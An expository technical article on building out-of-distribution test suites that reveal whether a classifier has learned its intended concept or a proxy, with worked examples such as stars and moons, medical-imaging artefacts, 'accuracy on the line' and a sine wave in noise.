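# Designing out-of-distribution test suites to check whether a classifier has learned the intended concept or a proxy

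## What a proxy is and why an ordinary test set misses it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as scans into healthy and diseased or statements into true and false. Most modern classifiers learn their rule from labelled examples, so their builders never write it down. An out-of-distribution test suite is a planned set of tests run under conditions unlike those of the training examples. It helps an evaluator find out which rule a classifier has learned.

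In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in which they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also bigger, so they covered more white pixels. The network could therefore classify the pictures correctly in at least three ways: by shape, by number of white pixels, or by position. It did very well on new pictures made in the same way, but dropped to random guessing when the stars and moons were in other places, because it had learned to classify them by position.

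The first test could not have revealed this, because all three rules pass it. The training pictures also contained no hint that shape was the right answer. People find shape the obvious choice, but they had that preference before they saw the pictures.

### The basic terms

The training data are the labelled examples the classifier learns from, here the pictures with stars and moons in their usual corners. An in-distribution test uses held-out examples produced in the same way as the training examples, in practice by shuffling one collection of pictures and setting part of it aside. Machine-learning papers call such a test i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". A shifted test set comes from conditions that differ from training in a stated way, such as the same stars and moons at random positions. Such data are called out-of-distribution, or OOD.

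The concept is the property that the classifier is meant to detect. The evaluator has to define it without reference to the training data, for example as "has the shape of a star" rather than "resembles the pictures labelled star". A proxy is any other feature or rule that gives mostly correct labels on the training data, as position does for stars and moons. Roughly equivalent terms are shortcut, spurious correlation, confounder and Clever Hans behaviour. The last is named after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was actually reading its questioners' faces.

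These names have competing definitions. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three in current use: a feature that works on in-distribution data but fails under shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny deliberate changes to the input can disrupt. The looser definition of a proxy is more useful for designing tests than any of these, because an evaluator can list proxies before running anything, without first showing that they fail or lack a causal link to the label.

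Whether a feature is a proxy depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) gives the example of a classifier for landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds usually appear against water, so the background is a good proxy for the bird. If the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the concept and the bird would be the proxy. This correlation exists in the world, so any representative collection of bird photographs will contain it. The paper contrasts it with correlations created by data collection, for instance when every waterbird picture carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. The signature is an artefact, which is a trace of how the data were made, collected or stored that is correlated with the label.

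Artefacts are often much harder to see than a signature. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a breast-screening classifier by adding abnormal cases from two outside datasets to the training data. All the normal cases still came from the original screening programme, so any trace of an outside dataset meant that a case was abnormal. Even after every image had gone through identical preprocessing, a model could identify which dataset an exam came from almost perfectly. The extra cases made the classifier worse on the original programme's test set.

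Each of the three datasets in that study is a source, meaning a dataset, site or generator whose examples share an origin. The generating process is the mechanism that produces the examples. For a mammogram, it includes the scanner and the clinic's practices; for the stars and moons, it is the program that draws and positions each shape.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a larger model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. For example, a probe might be trained to detect whether the sentence a language model is processing expresses positive or negative sentiment. Like any other classifier, a probe can learn a proxy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also points out that a property may be readable from the activations even though the larger model doesn't use it. A test suite for the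 probe therefore addresses only which rule the probe has learned, not which rule the larger model uses.

Many studies score classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose that stars are the positives, and a classifier gives three stars the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two moons the scores 0.6 and 0.1. The star scores higher in five of the six possible star-moon pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance level. A value near 0 means that the classifier separates the two groups well but gives the negatives the higher scores. A position rule would get an AUROC of 1 on the original stars and moons, about 0.5 with random positions, and 0 if the stars and moons swapped corners. This swap is a reversal, a shift under which the proxy points to the wrong label more often than to the right one.

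### Why a bigger test set does not help

Suppose the concept rule f and the proxy rule g give the same answer on every example that the training process can produce. An in-distribution test set contains only such examples, so f and g get the same number right, however large the test set is.

A larger test set measures accuracy more precisely. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 95%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 examples and about 0.02 points with a million. But f and g have the same accuracy, so measuring it more precisely doesn't distinguish them. AUROC has the same problem if the two rules also rank the examples alike.

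Perfect agreement is rare in real data, where a few cows stand on beaches. Let d be the share of training-like examples on which f and g disagree. Their accuracies can differ by at most d, because they give the same answer on every other example. If d is one in a thousand, a test set of 10,000 examples will contain about ten disagreements, and the two rules will score within about a tenth of a percentage point of each other. A classifier that scores 99.9% might be following the proxy exactly, or it might be following the concept with occasional errors. An evaluator who already suspects the proxy can reasonably examine those ten examples separately. This amounts to building a very small shifted test set by hand, and ten examples are too few to support a firm conclusion.

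A model that uses the proxy can even score higher in distribution than one that does not. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, and they may have based that judgement on things the photograph did not show. If so, the rule with the best in-distribution score has to use the ink, and a developer who keeps the model with the highest held-out score will tend to keep one that uses it.

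D'Amour and colleagues focus more on a different case, in which the concept would score as well as the proxy but nothing in the training procedure favours it. They trained classifiers several times, changing only incidental choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting point of training. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, the copies had equivalent held-out scores but behaved differently on tests of particular behaviours. An evaluator therefore cannot infer the learned rule from the training procedure, and a result for one trained copy may not hold for another.

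There is also little reason to expect a network to learn the concept through training alone. Li, Gai and Zhang trained a network on a two-class version of Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour correlates with their class. The network learned the colour quickly at the start of training, and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images increased the bias towards colour.

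The problem also occurs outside toy data. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for peripheral artery disease on images in which scanner and diagnosis were correlated. It performed well only when the test images preserved that correlation. Lie detectors for language models can fail in the same way. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that separated true answers from role-played falsehoods with an AUROC of 0.906. Its AUROC fell to 0.032 on questions where the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one obeyed it.

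### Robustness, OOD detection and the learned rule

People test classifiers on out-of-distribution (OOD) data to answer several different questions, and they can easily mistake the answer to one for the answer to another.

A classifier is robust if its accuracy holds up when conditions change, but a robust classifier may still rely on a proxy. Blurring the star and moon pictures, for example, leaves the shapes in their corners, so a position rule keeps its perfect score. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular robustness benchmarks have this defect, because their shifts do not change the proxies in a way that lowers the accuracy of models relying on them. They find that on most of these benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher accuracy under shift. This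 pattern should not be strong if the shift penalised proxies.

Averaging accuracy over a whole test set can also hide a classifier's reliance on a proxy. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched standard OOD test sets and found coherent subsets, sometimes covering more than half of the set, in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. A poor robustness result is ambiguous too, because heavy noise makes shapes hard to see and so lowers the accuracy even of a classifier that relies on shape.

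OOD detection means flagging inputs unlike the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe this and generalising to new conditions as "fundamentally different goals". They point out that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of the two. In one experiment, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs with a standard method that measures how far an input's internal features lie from the familiar ones. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats. Training for detection can also hurt generalisation. When they trained a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, its accuracy on shifted versions of familiar classes fell by more than 10%.

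Even a perfect OOD detector would not show which rule the classifier had learned. It could flag a star in a moon's corner as unusual whether the classifier called it a star or a moon. An airplane, the standard test case for detection, cannot show how a classifier separates cats from dogs, because neither label is correct. A test of the learned rule needs inputs that are unlike the training data but still have a right answer under the concept. Geirhos and colleagues require the same of any good OOD test, and rule out white noise for that reason.

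To identify the learned rule, an evaluator therefore needs inputs on which the candidate rules give different answers. A forum post, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, describes a clear example in which a language model was trained to separate code from prose using only Spanish code and English prose. When it was then given English code and Spanish prose, the model sorted them by language. The pattern of errors is more informative than the low accuracy because it matches what a language rule would produce. The test suites described below are designed to produce this kind of evidence.

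### The order of work

The work goes roughly as follows, with the stars and moons as the running case.

1. Name the rivals. Write down the concept and every proxy that could plausibly explain the in-distribution score: shape, pixel count, position.
2. Choose the shifts. Each one should make at least two of the rivals disagree. Random positions separate shape from position, and random sizes separate shape from pixel count.
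3. Build the cells. A cell is one combination of conditions, such as random positions with small shapes, and the suite is the whole collection of shifted test sets. Two conditions that often vary between cells are the noise scale, the size of the irrelevant variation (speckle on the picture, say), and the signal scale, the size of the pattern to be detected (the contrast of the star against its background).
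4. Check the suite on known-rule classifiers, which are classifiers built or trained so that the evaluator knows whether they use the concept or the proxy. A few lines of code that look only at position should fail where the suite is meant to catch position.
5. Score the classifier under test on each cell separately.
6. Interpret the scores, which means working out which rivals they exclude. If somebody later thinks of a fourth rule, such as counting sharp corners, the old scores exclude it only if some cell happened to set it against shape.

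## Listing the rival rules and choosing a shift that separates them

An evaluator can do most of the early work before making any test pictures. The first step is to define the concept as a labelling rule that someone who has never seen the training data could apply to a new picture. For the stars and moons, the rule might be that a picture shows a star if the white figure has straight points and a moon if it is a crescent, regardless of its position or size.

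This is harder with real tasks, and the difficulty often exposes a problem with the labels. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a classifier for collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis, and the classifier learned to look for the tube. An X-ray of a patient whose lung has re-expanded but whose tube is still in place would separate the two rules. It is a negative case if the intended concept is "there is air between the lung and the chest wall", but a positive one if the concept is "the patient's record lists a collapsed lung". An evaluator can't label the X-ray without first choosing between these wordings.

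### Finding the rivals

Most rival rules come from the record of how the dataset's makers collected each class, because a classifier may be able to detect any difference in how they handled positives and negatives. The trade publication ITN Online reported on researchers who rebuilt the kind of dataset behind several published COVID-19 X-ray classifiers, in which an image's source could predict the diagnosis perfectly. Their networks did well on held-out images from the same dataset, but their accuracy fell by half on images from outside it. Anyone with the collection record could have listed "comes from the first source" as a rival rule without training a classifier.

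The record often shows how strong a proxy is, too. In an experiment in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020), the pneumonia X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health and a medical centre in Guangzhou. The US source supplied 90% of the pneumonia patients in one training set, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test set. If the healthy patients were split the opposite way in each set, a rule based only on the source would score about 85% in training and 10% in the test, and the evaluator could calculate both figures in advance.

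Evaluators won't find every proxy in the collection record, so they also train partial-input baselines. These are simple classifiers given only a part of each input that shouldn't be enough to determine the label. If such a baseline scores well above chance, that part contains a proxy.

The best-known case comes from natural language inference, where a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The classifier should need both sentences to decide. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) reports that a simple text classifier trained on hypotheses alone was right on about 67% of SNLI, then a standard dataset for the task, and about 53% of the later MultiNLI. Guessing would have been right about a third of the time. The classifier could do this because the crowd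 workers who wrote the hypotheses fell into habits. They had to write one sentence that was true given the premise, one that might be true and one that was false, and an easy way to write a false sentence is to include "nobody" or "not". The list of rival rules for any classifier trained on these data should therefore include "if the hypothesis contains a negation, it contradicts the premise".

The same method works for images. In the pneumonia experiment, the average X-ray images from the two sources differed visibly along the top edge, so an evaluator could train a baseline on that strip alone. For the stars and moons, one baseline would use only the number of white pixels and another only the figure's coordinates.

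A high baseline score shows that a proxy is available, but not that the full classifier uses it. A chance-level score excludes only rules that use nothing beyond the part of the input given to the baseline. For example, a hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect the proxy rule "the two sentences share most of their words, so the first implies the second", because applying that rule requires both sentences.

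### Predicting each rule's score

After listing the rival rules, the evaluator can work out what each would score on each candidate test set. The table below gives these scores for the stars and moons, assuming equal numbers of each. "Equal areas" means that stars and moons cover the same number of white pixels.

| Candidate test set | Shape rule | White-pixel rule | Position rule |
|---|---|---|---|
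| New pictures made as in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, slightly blurred | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random positions | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Equal areas, original corners | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Random positions, equal areas | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Swapped corners, original sizes | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Swapped corners, equal areas | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Swapped corners, moons larger than stars | 100% | 0% | 0% |

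The first two test sets can't separate the three rules, because all three make the same predictions on them. Random positions with equal areas would separate the shape rule from both rivals but not the rivals from each other. Of the eight test sets, only swapped corners with equal areas leads each rule to a different prediction.

A score of 50% is also harder to interpret than a score of 0%. A classifier that follows position would get half the randomly placed pictures right, but so would one that was guessing because the pictures were unfamiliar. Hardly anything except a position rule would make a classifier get every picture with swapped corners wrong.

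The column for the shape rule is correct only if the shape is still as easy to see as before. If the new figures are so small that even a shape rule would get only 70%, the table has to list 70%, and the test loses much of its power to separate the rules.

*OoDBench+*, a framework summarised in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), divides shifts into two kinds. In a diversity shift, the test inputs come from a region that training did not cover, but the process that generates the data stays the same. In a correlation shift, the link between a proxy and the label changes or reverses. Swapping the corners is a pure correlation shift, since every position in the test also occurred in training. Drawing the figures in an unfamiliar shade of white would be a diversity shift, and all three rules would still classify them correctly. So test data can look very different from the training data without separating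 any of the rules.

### How much the proxy has to weaken

The table assumes that each classifier follows only one rule. Trained classifiers usually combine features, and in a realistic test set the proxy often still predicts the label, but less reliably than in training. A small calculation shows the effect of these two differences.

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier receives two features: a core feature, which carries the concept and equals y plus noise, and a proxy, which equals 2y plus noise. The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, so the proxy is the clearer signal. The most accurate rule on this data weights each feature by its mean when y = +1, so it adds the core feature to twice the proxy and predicts +1 if the total is positive.

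Now multiply the proxy's mean by a number ρ in the test set. At ρ = 1 nothing has changed, at ρ = 0 the proxy carries no information, and at ρ = −1 it points the wrong way as strongly as it once pointed the right way. For a positive example, the total has a mean of 1 + 2 × 2ρ = 1 + 4ρ. Its variance is 1 + 2² = 5. The rule is right when the total is above zero, which happens with probability

Φ((1 + 4ρ)/√5),

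where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Negative examples give the same figure by symmetry. A rule that uses only the core feature is right with probability Φ(1), or 84.1%, whatever happens to the proxy.

The next table gives the accuracies for four rules that put different weights on the proxy. The last one is the best training rule.

| Weight on the proxy (core feature = 1) | ρ = 1 (as in training) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −1 |
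|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 91.0% | 81.4% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 67.3% | 9.0% |

Halving the proxy lowers the accuracy of the best training rule by almost eight percentage points, but that rule still beats the core-only rule by about seven. An evaluator who ranked the classifiers by accuracy on this shifted test set would conclude that the one relying most on the concept was the worst. Accuracy ranks them correctly only when (1 + 4ρ)/√5 is below 1, which requires ρ to be below about 0.31.

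The threshold depends on the proxy's original strength. If the proxy's mean is r times the core feature's mean, the best training rule does worse than the core-only rule once ρ is below 1/(1 + √(1 + r²)). This threshold is always less than one half, so in this model halving the proxy is never enough to put the core-only rule ahead. The threshold shrinks as r grows, to about 0.09 for a proxy ten times as strong as the core feature, but it stays above zero, so removing the proxy completely is always enough.

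The drop in accuracy is a better guide than the ranking only if the shift leaves the core feature intact, as in the table, where only the rules that use the proxy lose accuracy. Most real shifts make everything harder. Suppose that heavy blur halves the means of both features. The best training rule falls from 98.7% to 86.8%, and the core-only rule falls from 84.1% to 69.1%, so the rule that ignores the proxy loses more points. The ranking depends on how much the proxy weakens relative to the concept. If the shift multiplies the core feature's mean by c, it has to multiply the proxy's mean by less than 0.31c for the core-only rule to rank higher.

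Adding noise to the proxy also weakens it. In the same example, the noise on the proxy must reach about 2.45 times its original size before the core-only rule does better. However much noise the evaluator adds, the best training rule never scores below 50%, and only a reversal can produce scores near zero, which are far more informative.

### Accuracy on the line

Researchers usually judge shifted test sets by running many models on them. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test set against its in-distribution accuracy, rescaling both axes with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which turns 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. R² (1 is a perfect fit) was 0.997 for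 a re-collected version of CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs), 0.996 for a re-collected ImageNet and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Training a model for longer, using more data of the same kind or changing its settings moved it along the line but not off it.

The two-feature calculation helps to explain why. Miller and colleagues prove a result for data of the same general kind, with bell-curve noise and many features. Their shift multiplies the whole signal by α and the noise by γ, and then adds a push in a random direction. For any linear classifier that doesn't depend on that direction,

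Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy),

with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of features. Every classifier sits on one line because the shift weakens every part of the signal by the same factor. This is the blur example again. A shift that treats concept and proxy alike preserves the ranking of the classifiers, including the advantage of those that use the proxy.

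Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if its shifts leave the proxies useful in this way, and they derive conditions under which a shift can reliably assess a model's reliance on proxies. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a shorter abstract, gives one such condition. The proxy's correlation with the label must reverse, or its signal must become sufficiently weak relative to its noise. In the two-feature example, the thresholds for "sufficiently" are 0.31 for the mean and 2.45 for the noise.

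When the condition holds, the strong upward line should disappear, because the feature that raises a model's in-distribution accuracy lowers its shifted accuracy. In the second table, in-distribution accuracy rises from 84.1% to 98.7% down the rows. Shifted accuracy mostly rises with it at ρ = 0.5, but falls from 84.1% to 67.3% at ρ = 0 and drops sharply at ρ = −1.

Salaudeen and colleagues then checked datasets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which contains seven image datasets. WILDS covers real-world shifts in data such as medical images, satellite pictures and text. According to Stanford HAI, many of the image datasets showed accuracy on the line, so by this standard they are misspecified. The team also examined Civil Comments, a set of two million comments from news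 sites, and found that proxies were a concern in text as well. They recommend preferring benchmarks that do not show accuracy on the line.

If they are right, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's earlier comparison gives little evidence about whether specialised methods for generalising to new conditions worked. In that comparison, ordinary training, done carefully, matched the best of those methods. Many of them aim to ignore unstable features, and a method that succeeded in this would lose accuracy on a test set where the proxy still helps, as the core-only rule does at ρ = 0.5.

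*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) contrasts Colored-MNIST, Waterbirds (pictures of birds on land and water) and CelebA (faces), where the proxy is simple and shifts strongly, with DomainBed-style data, where the shifts are subtle and spread over many features. But even a strong shift does not guarantee a large score gap between a classifier that can use the proxy and one that cannot. In the paper's Colored-MNIST experiment, ordinary training on 500 examples reached 69.0% on the shifted test, against 82.0% for a reference model that worked on grey images. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 90.0% and 93.0%. The gap depends on how the classifier was trained as well as on the test set, so a shift that exposed one classifier may not expose another equally well.

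The line is also an uncertain sign of misspecification, because it depends on which models are plotted. Suppose every model in the two-feature example weights the features 1 to 2, and the models differ only in how much extra noise they add to the total. Their rescaled accuracies lie on a perfect line with slope (1 + 4ρ)/5. At ρ = 0 the slope is 0.2, so better models still do better under shift, even though the test has removed the proxy completely and a core-only rule would land far above the line. A plot of models that all rely on the proxy to the same degree can't show whether the test would catch that reliance. Adding some models that rely on it much less, and seeing where they land, can show this.

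### Does the line show that harmful proxies are rare?

Many researchers interpret the line the opposite way, as Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge in their study of aggregation. If proxies that help in training and hurt elsewhere were common, models with higher in-distribution accuracy should often do worse under shift. Across thousands of models and many shifts, they usually do better, so such proxies may be rare in practice, and the worry may come from artificial examples like Colored-MNIST.

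There is evidence for this. Several of the shifts that Miller and colleagues studied came from applications, such as satellite images from later years. *When Shift Happens* (2025) cites benchmarks that show the same pattern in real tabular data, where ordinary methods consistently matched or beat methods designed for shifts. One possible reason is that the features in such tables mostly cause the outcome, and a link from cause to effect is more likely to survive a change of conditions than one from effect to cause. Ordinary methods also did better on the paper's own synthetic data.

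But the line doesn't show that there are no harmful proxies. At ρ = 0.5 in the two-feature example, a strong proxy exists, the best models rely on it heavily, and accuracy under shift still mostly rises with accuracy in training. The line appears because this test left the proxy useful. Another test on the same models could reverse their ranking. A line can therefore appear when there is no proxy, when the shift leaves the proxy unchanged, or when the shift weakens it a little.

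*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compared models' accuracy on different parts of datasets with known proxies. After a probit transform, the relation between accuracy on one part and accuracy on another was a straight line without spurious correlations but remained curved with them. The shape of the plot therefore gives some information about the proxies that matter in a given test, but not about how common they are in untested conditions. A straight line can also result from averaging over subsets in which the relation is reversed.

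Camelyon17, a set of tissue samples in which the classifier has to detect tumours, is an exception. Its shifted test set comes from a hospital that supplied no training data, and Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relationship between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy at that hospital. Among models with 95% in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The hospitals stain and photograph their samples differently, so a proxy in the staining is a plausible cause of this spread. Strong data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, greatly reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it. Miller and colleagues suggest that the spread may also arise because many samples come from the same slide or hospital and resemble one another, which makes the effective test set smaller than the number of samples.

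So the opposing reading is partly right, but it applies to deployment. If a developer knows that future data will resemble these benchmarks, the most accurate model in distribution is usually a good choice, even if it relies on a proxy. But its accuracy gives an evaluator little help in finding out which rule it has learned, and the shifts in the COVID-19 and chest-tube cases were not benign.

### Label noise can break the line

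The lack of a line doesn't show that a test set is good at finding proxies, just as a line doesn't show that proxies are absent. Random noise alone can blur the line. When Miller and colleagues added equal noise in every direction to CIFAR-10 pictures, R² fell to 0.44, though it was 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations as the pictures themselves. Neither kind of noise was designed to alter a particular proxy.

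Wrong labels in the training data can weaken the correlation between models' in-distribution accuracy and their accuracy under shift, or even make it negative. In one experiment in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks of different widths on a version of Colored-MNIST until each network fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy did better on the shifted test when few labels were wrong, but worse when many were.

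The second experiment tested whether classifiers could recognise what stood on the ground in satellite images. Sanyal and colleagues arranged the training data so that 90% of the images followed a fixed pairing of label and world region. They then added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and trained about 400 models. Among models that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under the shift. Among models that did not fit them all, the two accuracies were still positively related, though less strongly than with clean labels.

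The explanation starts with what a classifier has to do to fit a wrong label. The concept can't help, because it points to the right one. The classifier therefore has to put weight on other features that happen to distinguish that example, and these weights do little harm until a shift moves the features. Sanyal and colleagues make this precise for a linear classifier. Suppose it puts weight on k irrelevant features, with each weight between τ and M in size, and that the shift pushes against those weights with average strength g. Let C be the highest score the classifier gives to any example and σ the spread of the shift. If C is no larger than kτg, the shift flips a positively classified example with a probability of at least

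1 − exp(−k(τg − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)).

The bound rises with the number of irrelevant features in use. In simulations with one useful feature, 299 irrelevant ones and 20% of the labels flipped, larger training sets made the classifier use more of the irrelevant features. They also raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data.

Those simulations are less alarming than they sound, because Sanyal and colleagues built the shift from the trained classifier itself, pushing each irrelevant feature in the direction opposite to its weight. Miller and colleagues' theorem does not cover such a shift, because it requires the shift's direction to be independent of the model. When Sanyal and colleagues made the shift nearly perpendicular to the weights, the usual upward line returned. Their two image experiments did not build the shift from the classifier, so they are better evidence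 that the effect can occur in practice.

The satellite experiment also suggests that an upward line can appear even when models rely on the proxy. Sanyal and colleagues trained models on cleanly labelled data with the 90% region pairing, then tested them on the standard WILDS test set, which had not been rearranged to follow that pairing. The line still sloped upwards. They conclude that the proxy without label noise was not enough to reverse the slope in these datasets, though further experiments suggested that the proxy was necessary for the reversal. Models would produce this pattern if they differed mainly in general skill and relied on region to a similar degree, as in the example with slope 0.2.

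An evaluator choosing a shift should therefore start with the predicted scores, because they show which rule should fail and by how much, and use the plot of many models as a secondary check. If the plot slopes downwards, the evaluator should estimate how many labels are wrong and repeat the plot with models that stopped training before fitting all the training labels. An upward slope would then suggest that memorising wrong labels contributed to the reversal.

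## Varying the generating process, the noise scale and the signal scale

Many classifiers have to find a pattern in noise, such as a radio signal in static or a planet's regular tug in a star's motion. For these classifiers, changing the noise scale in the test data tests whether the learned rule depends on the overall size of the inputs. Changing the signal scale tests whether the rule still responds to the pattern at sizes that training did not cover. Changing the generating process, for example by using a different simulator, signal shape or kind of noise, tests whether the rule depends on something specific to the process that generated the training data.

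### A constructed example: a sine wave in noise

This example is constructed, and its scores are calculated rather than taken from a trained classifier. The task is to decide whether a series of 200 numbers contains a repeating wave. In the training data, each negative is white noise, meaning independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each positive is the same noise plus a sine wave of amplitude A, which has a random phase and completes a whole number of cycles, from 1 to 99, within the series. In training, A and σ are both 1.

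The concept is the presence of the wave, and the proxy is the total variance. A sine wave has a variance of A²/2, so positives have a variance of about σ² + A²/2 = 1.5 and negatives of about 1.0. The proxy rule is "positive if the variance is above 1.2". It ignores the order of the numbers, so shuffling the values within each series would not change its answers.

The sample variance of a finite series fluctuates around its expected value. For 200 numbers, the standard deviation of the sample variance is σ²√(2/200) for pure noise and √((2σ⁴ + 2A²σ²)/200) for a positive, which gives 0.10 and 0.14 in training. By the normal approximation, 2.3% of negatives have a sample variance above 1.2 and 1.7% of positives have one below it, so the proxy rule is about 98% accurate.

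A better rule uses the periodogram, which measures how much of a series' variation lies at each frequency. White noise spreads its variation evenly, while a sine wave puts all of its own at one frequency. The periodogram rule flags a series if the highest value exceeds a threshold. *A simple test for periodic signals in red noise* gives the threshold for a false-alarm probability ε over n′ frequencies:

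γ = −2 ln[1 − (1 − ε)^(1/n′)].

For a 1% false alarm rate across 99 frequencies, the threshold γ is 18.4, on a scale where white noise averages 2. A sine wave adds 200 × A²/(2σ²) at its frequency, or 100 in training, so the rule detects practically every wave. For simplicity, the rule uses the true noise level of each series.

The table gives the accuracy of both rules in seven cells with equal numbers of positives and negatives. The last column of conditions, the signal-to-noise ratio, is explained below.

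| Cell | Signal-to-noise ratio | Variance rule | Periodogram rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training (A = 1, σ = 1) | 0.5 | 98% | 99.5% |
| More noise (σ = 1.5) | 0.22 | 50% | 99% |
| Both scales doubled (A = 2, σ = 2) | 0.5 | 50% | 99.5% |
| Weaker signal (A = 0.5) | 0.125 | 61% | 89% |
| Square wave of amplitude 0.71, old noise | 0.5 | 98% | 99.5% |
| Positives with σ² = 0.5, negatives with σ² = 1.5 | 1 | 2% | 99.5% |
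| Negatives of autocorrelated noise, old positives | 0.5 | 93% | 60% |

With σ = 1.5, even pure noise has a variance of 2.25, so the variance rule flags everything and half of its answers are right. The same happens when both scales double, but this cell is easier to interpret because each series is a training series multiplied by two and contains the same information about the wave. If a classifier's accuracy falls here, its rule must depend on absolute size.

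But that cell tests nothing if the classifier's preprocessing rescales each input, because the doubled series then become identical to the originals. Such rescaling is common. For example, Anderson, Basu and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of a convolutional autoencoder designed to remove electronic noise*, scaled every pulse from a germanium detector to the same height, which made the originally larger pulses look less noisy. With such preprocessing, an evaluator can vary only the ratio of signal to noise. Scaling every training series to unit variance would also have removed the variance proxy from the example.

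Switching to a square wave changes the generating process but doesn't test whether the classifier relies on variance, because the square wave's amplitude gives it the same variance as the old sine wave. The variance rule therefore still scores 98%. The evaluator also has to decide whether a square wave counts as a positive. It does if the concept is "contains a repeating wave", but not if the concept is "contains a sine wave". A new process also may not remove the proxies that came from the old one, because two generators can share an artefact, as image generators do when they save in the same file format.

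### The signal-to-noise ratio and the best achievable score

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the average power of the signal divided by that of the noise. In the example it equals A²/(2σ²), which is 0.5 in training. Engineers usually express it in decibels, as ten times its base-10 logarithm, so the training SNR is about −3 dB and the weak-signal cell is at −9 dB.

In the weak-signal cell, the variance rule detects about 25% of the waves, down from 98%. The periodogram rule, which tests for the wave itself, also drops, from nearly 100% to about 79%, because some series at this SNR no longer contain enough evidence of a wave. Part of any classifier's fall in this cell therefore comes from lost information rather than from reliance on a proxy, so an evaluator needs an estimate of the best score that any rule could achieve there.

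For one exactly known signal in independent Gaussian noise, this score is known from theory. The matched filter multiplies the series by the expected signal, point by point, and flags the series if the products add up to more than a set threshold. *Generalized Approach to Matched Filtering using Neural Networks* (2021) explains that no other rule finds more signals at the same false-alarm rate in this setting, but that this is no longer guaranteed when the noise is unknown or non-Gaussian. With A = 0.5 and 1% false alarms, a matched filter finds 99.6% of the waves.

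But 99.6% is an unrealistic target for any classifier here, because the matched filter is given the frequency and phase of each wave in advance. A rule given only the frequency would detect about 98%, and the periodogram rule, which is given neither, detects 79%. If that rule also had to estimate the noise level from the series, it would detect about 76%. The right ceiling depends on what the classifier could legitimately have learned in training.

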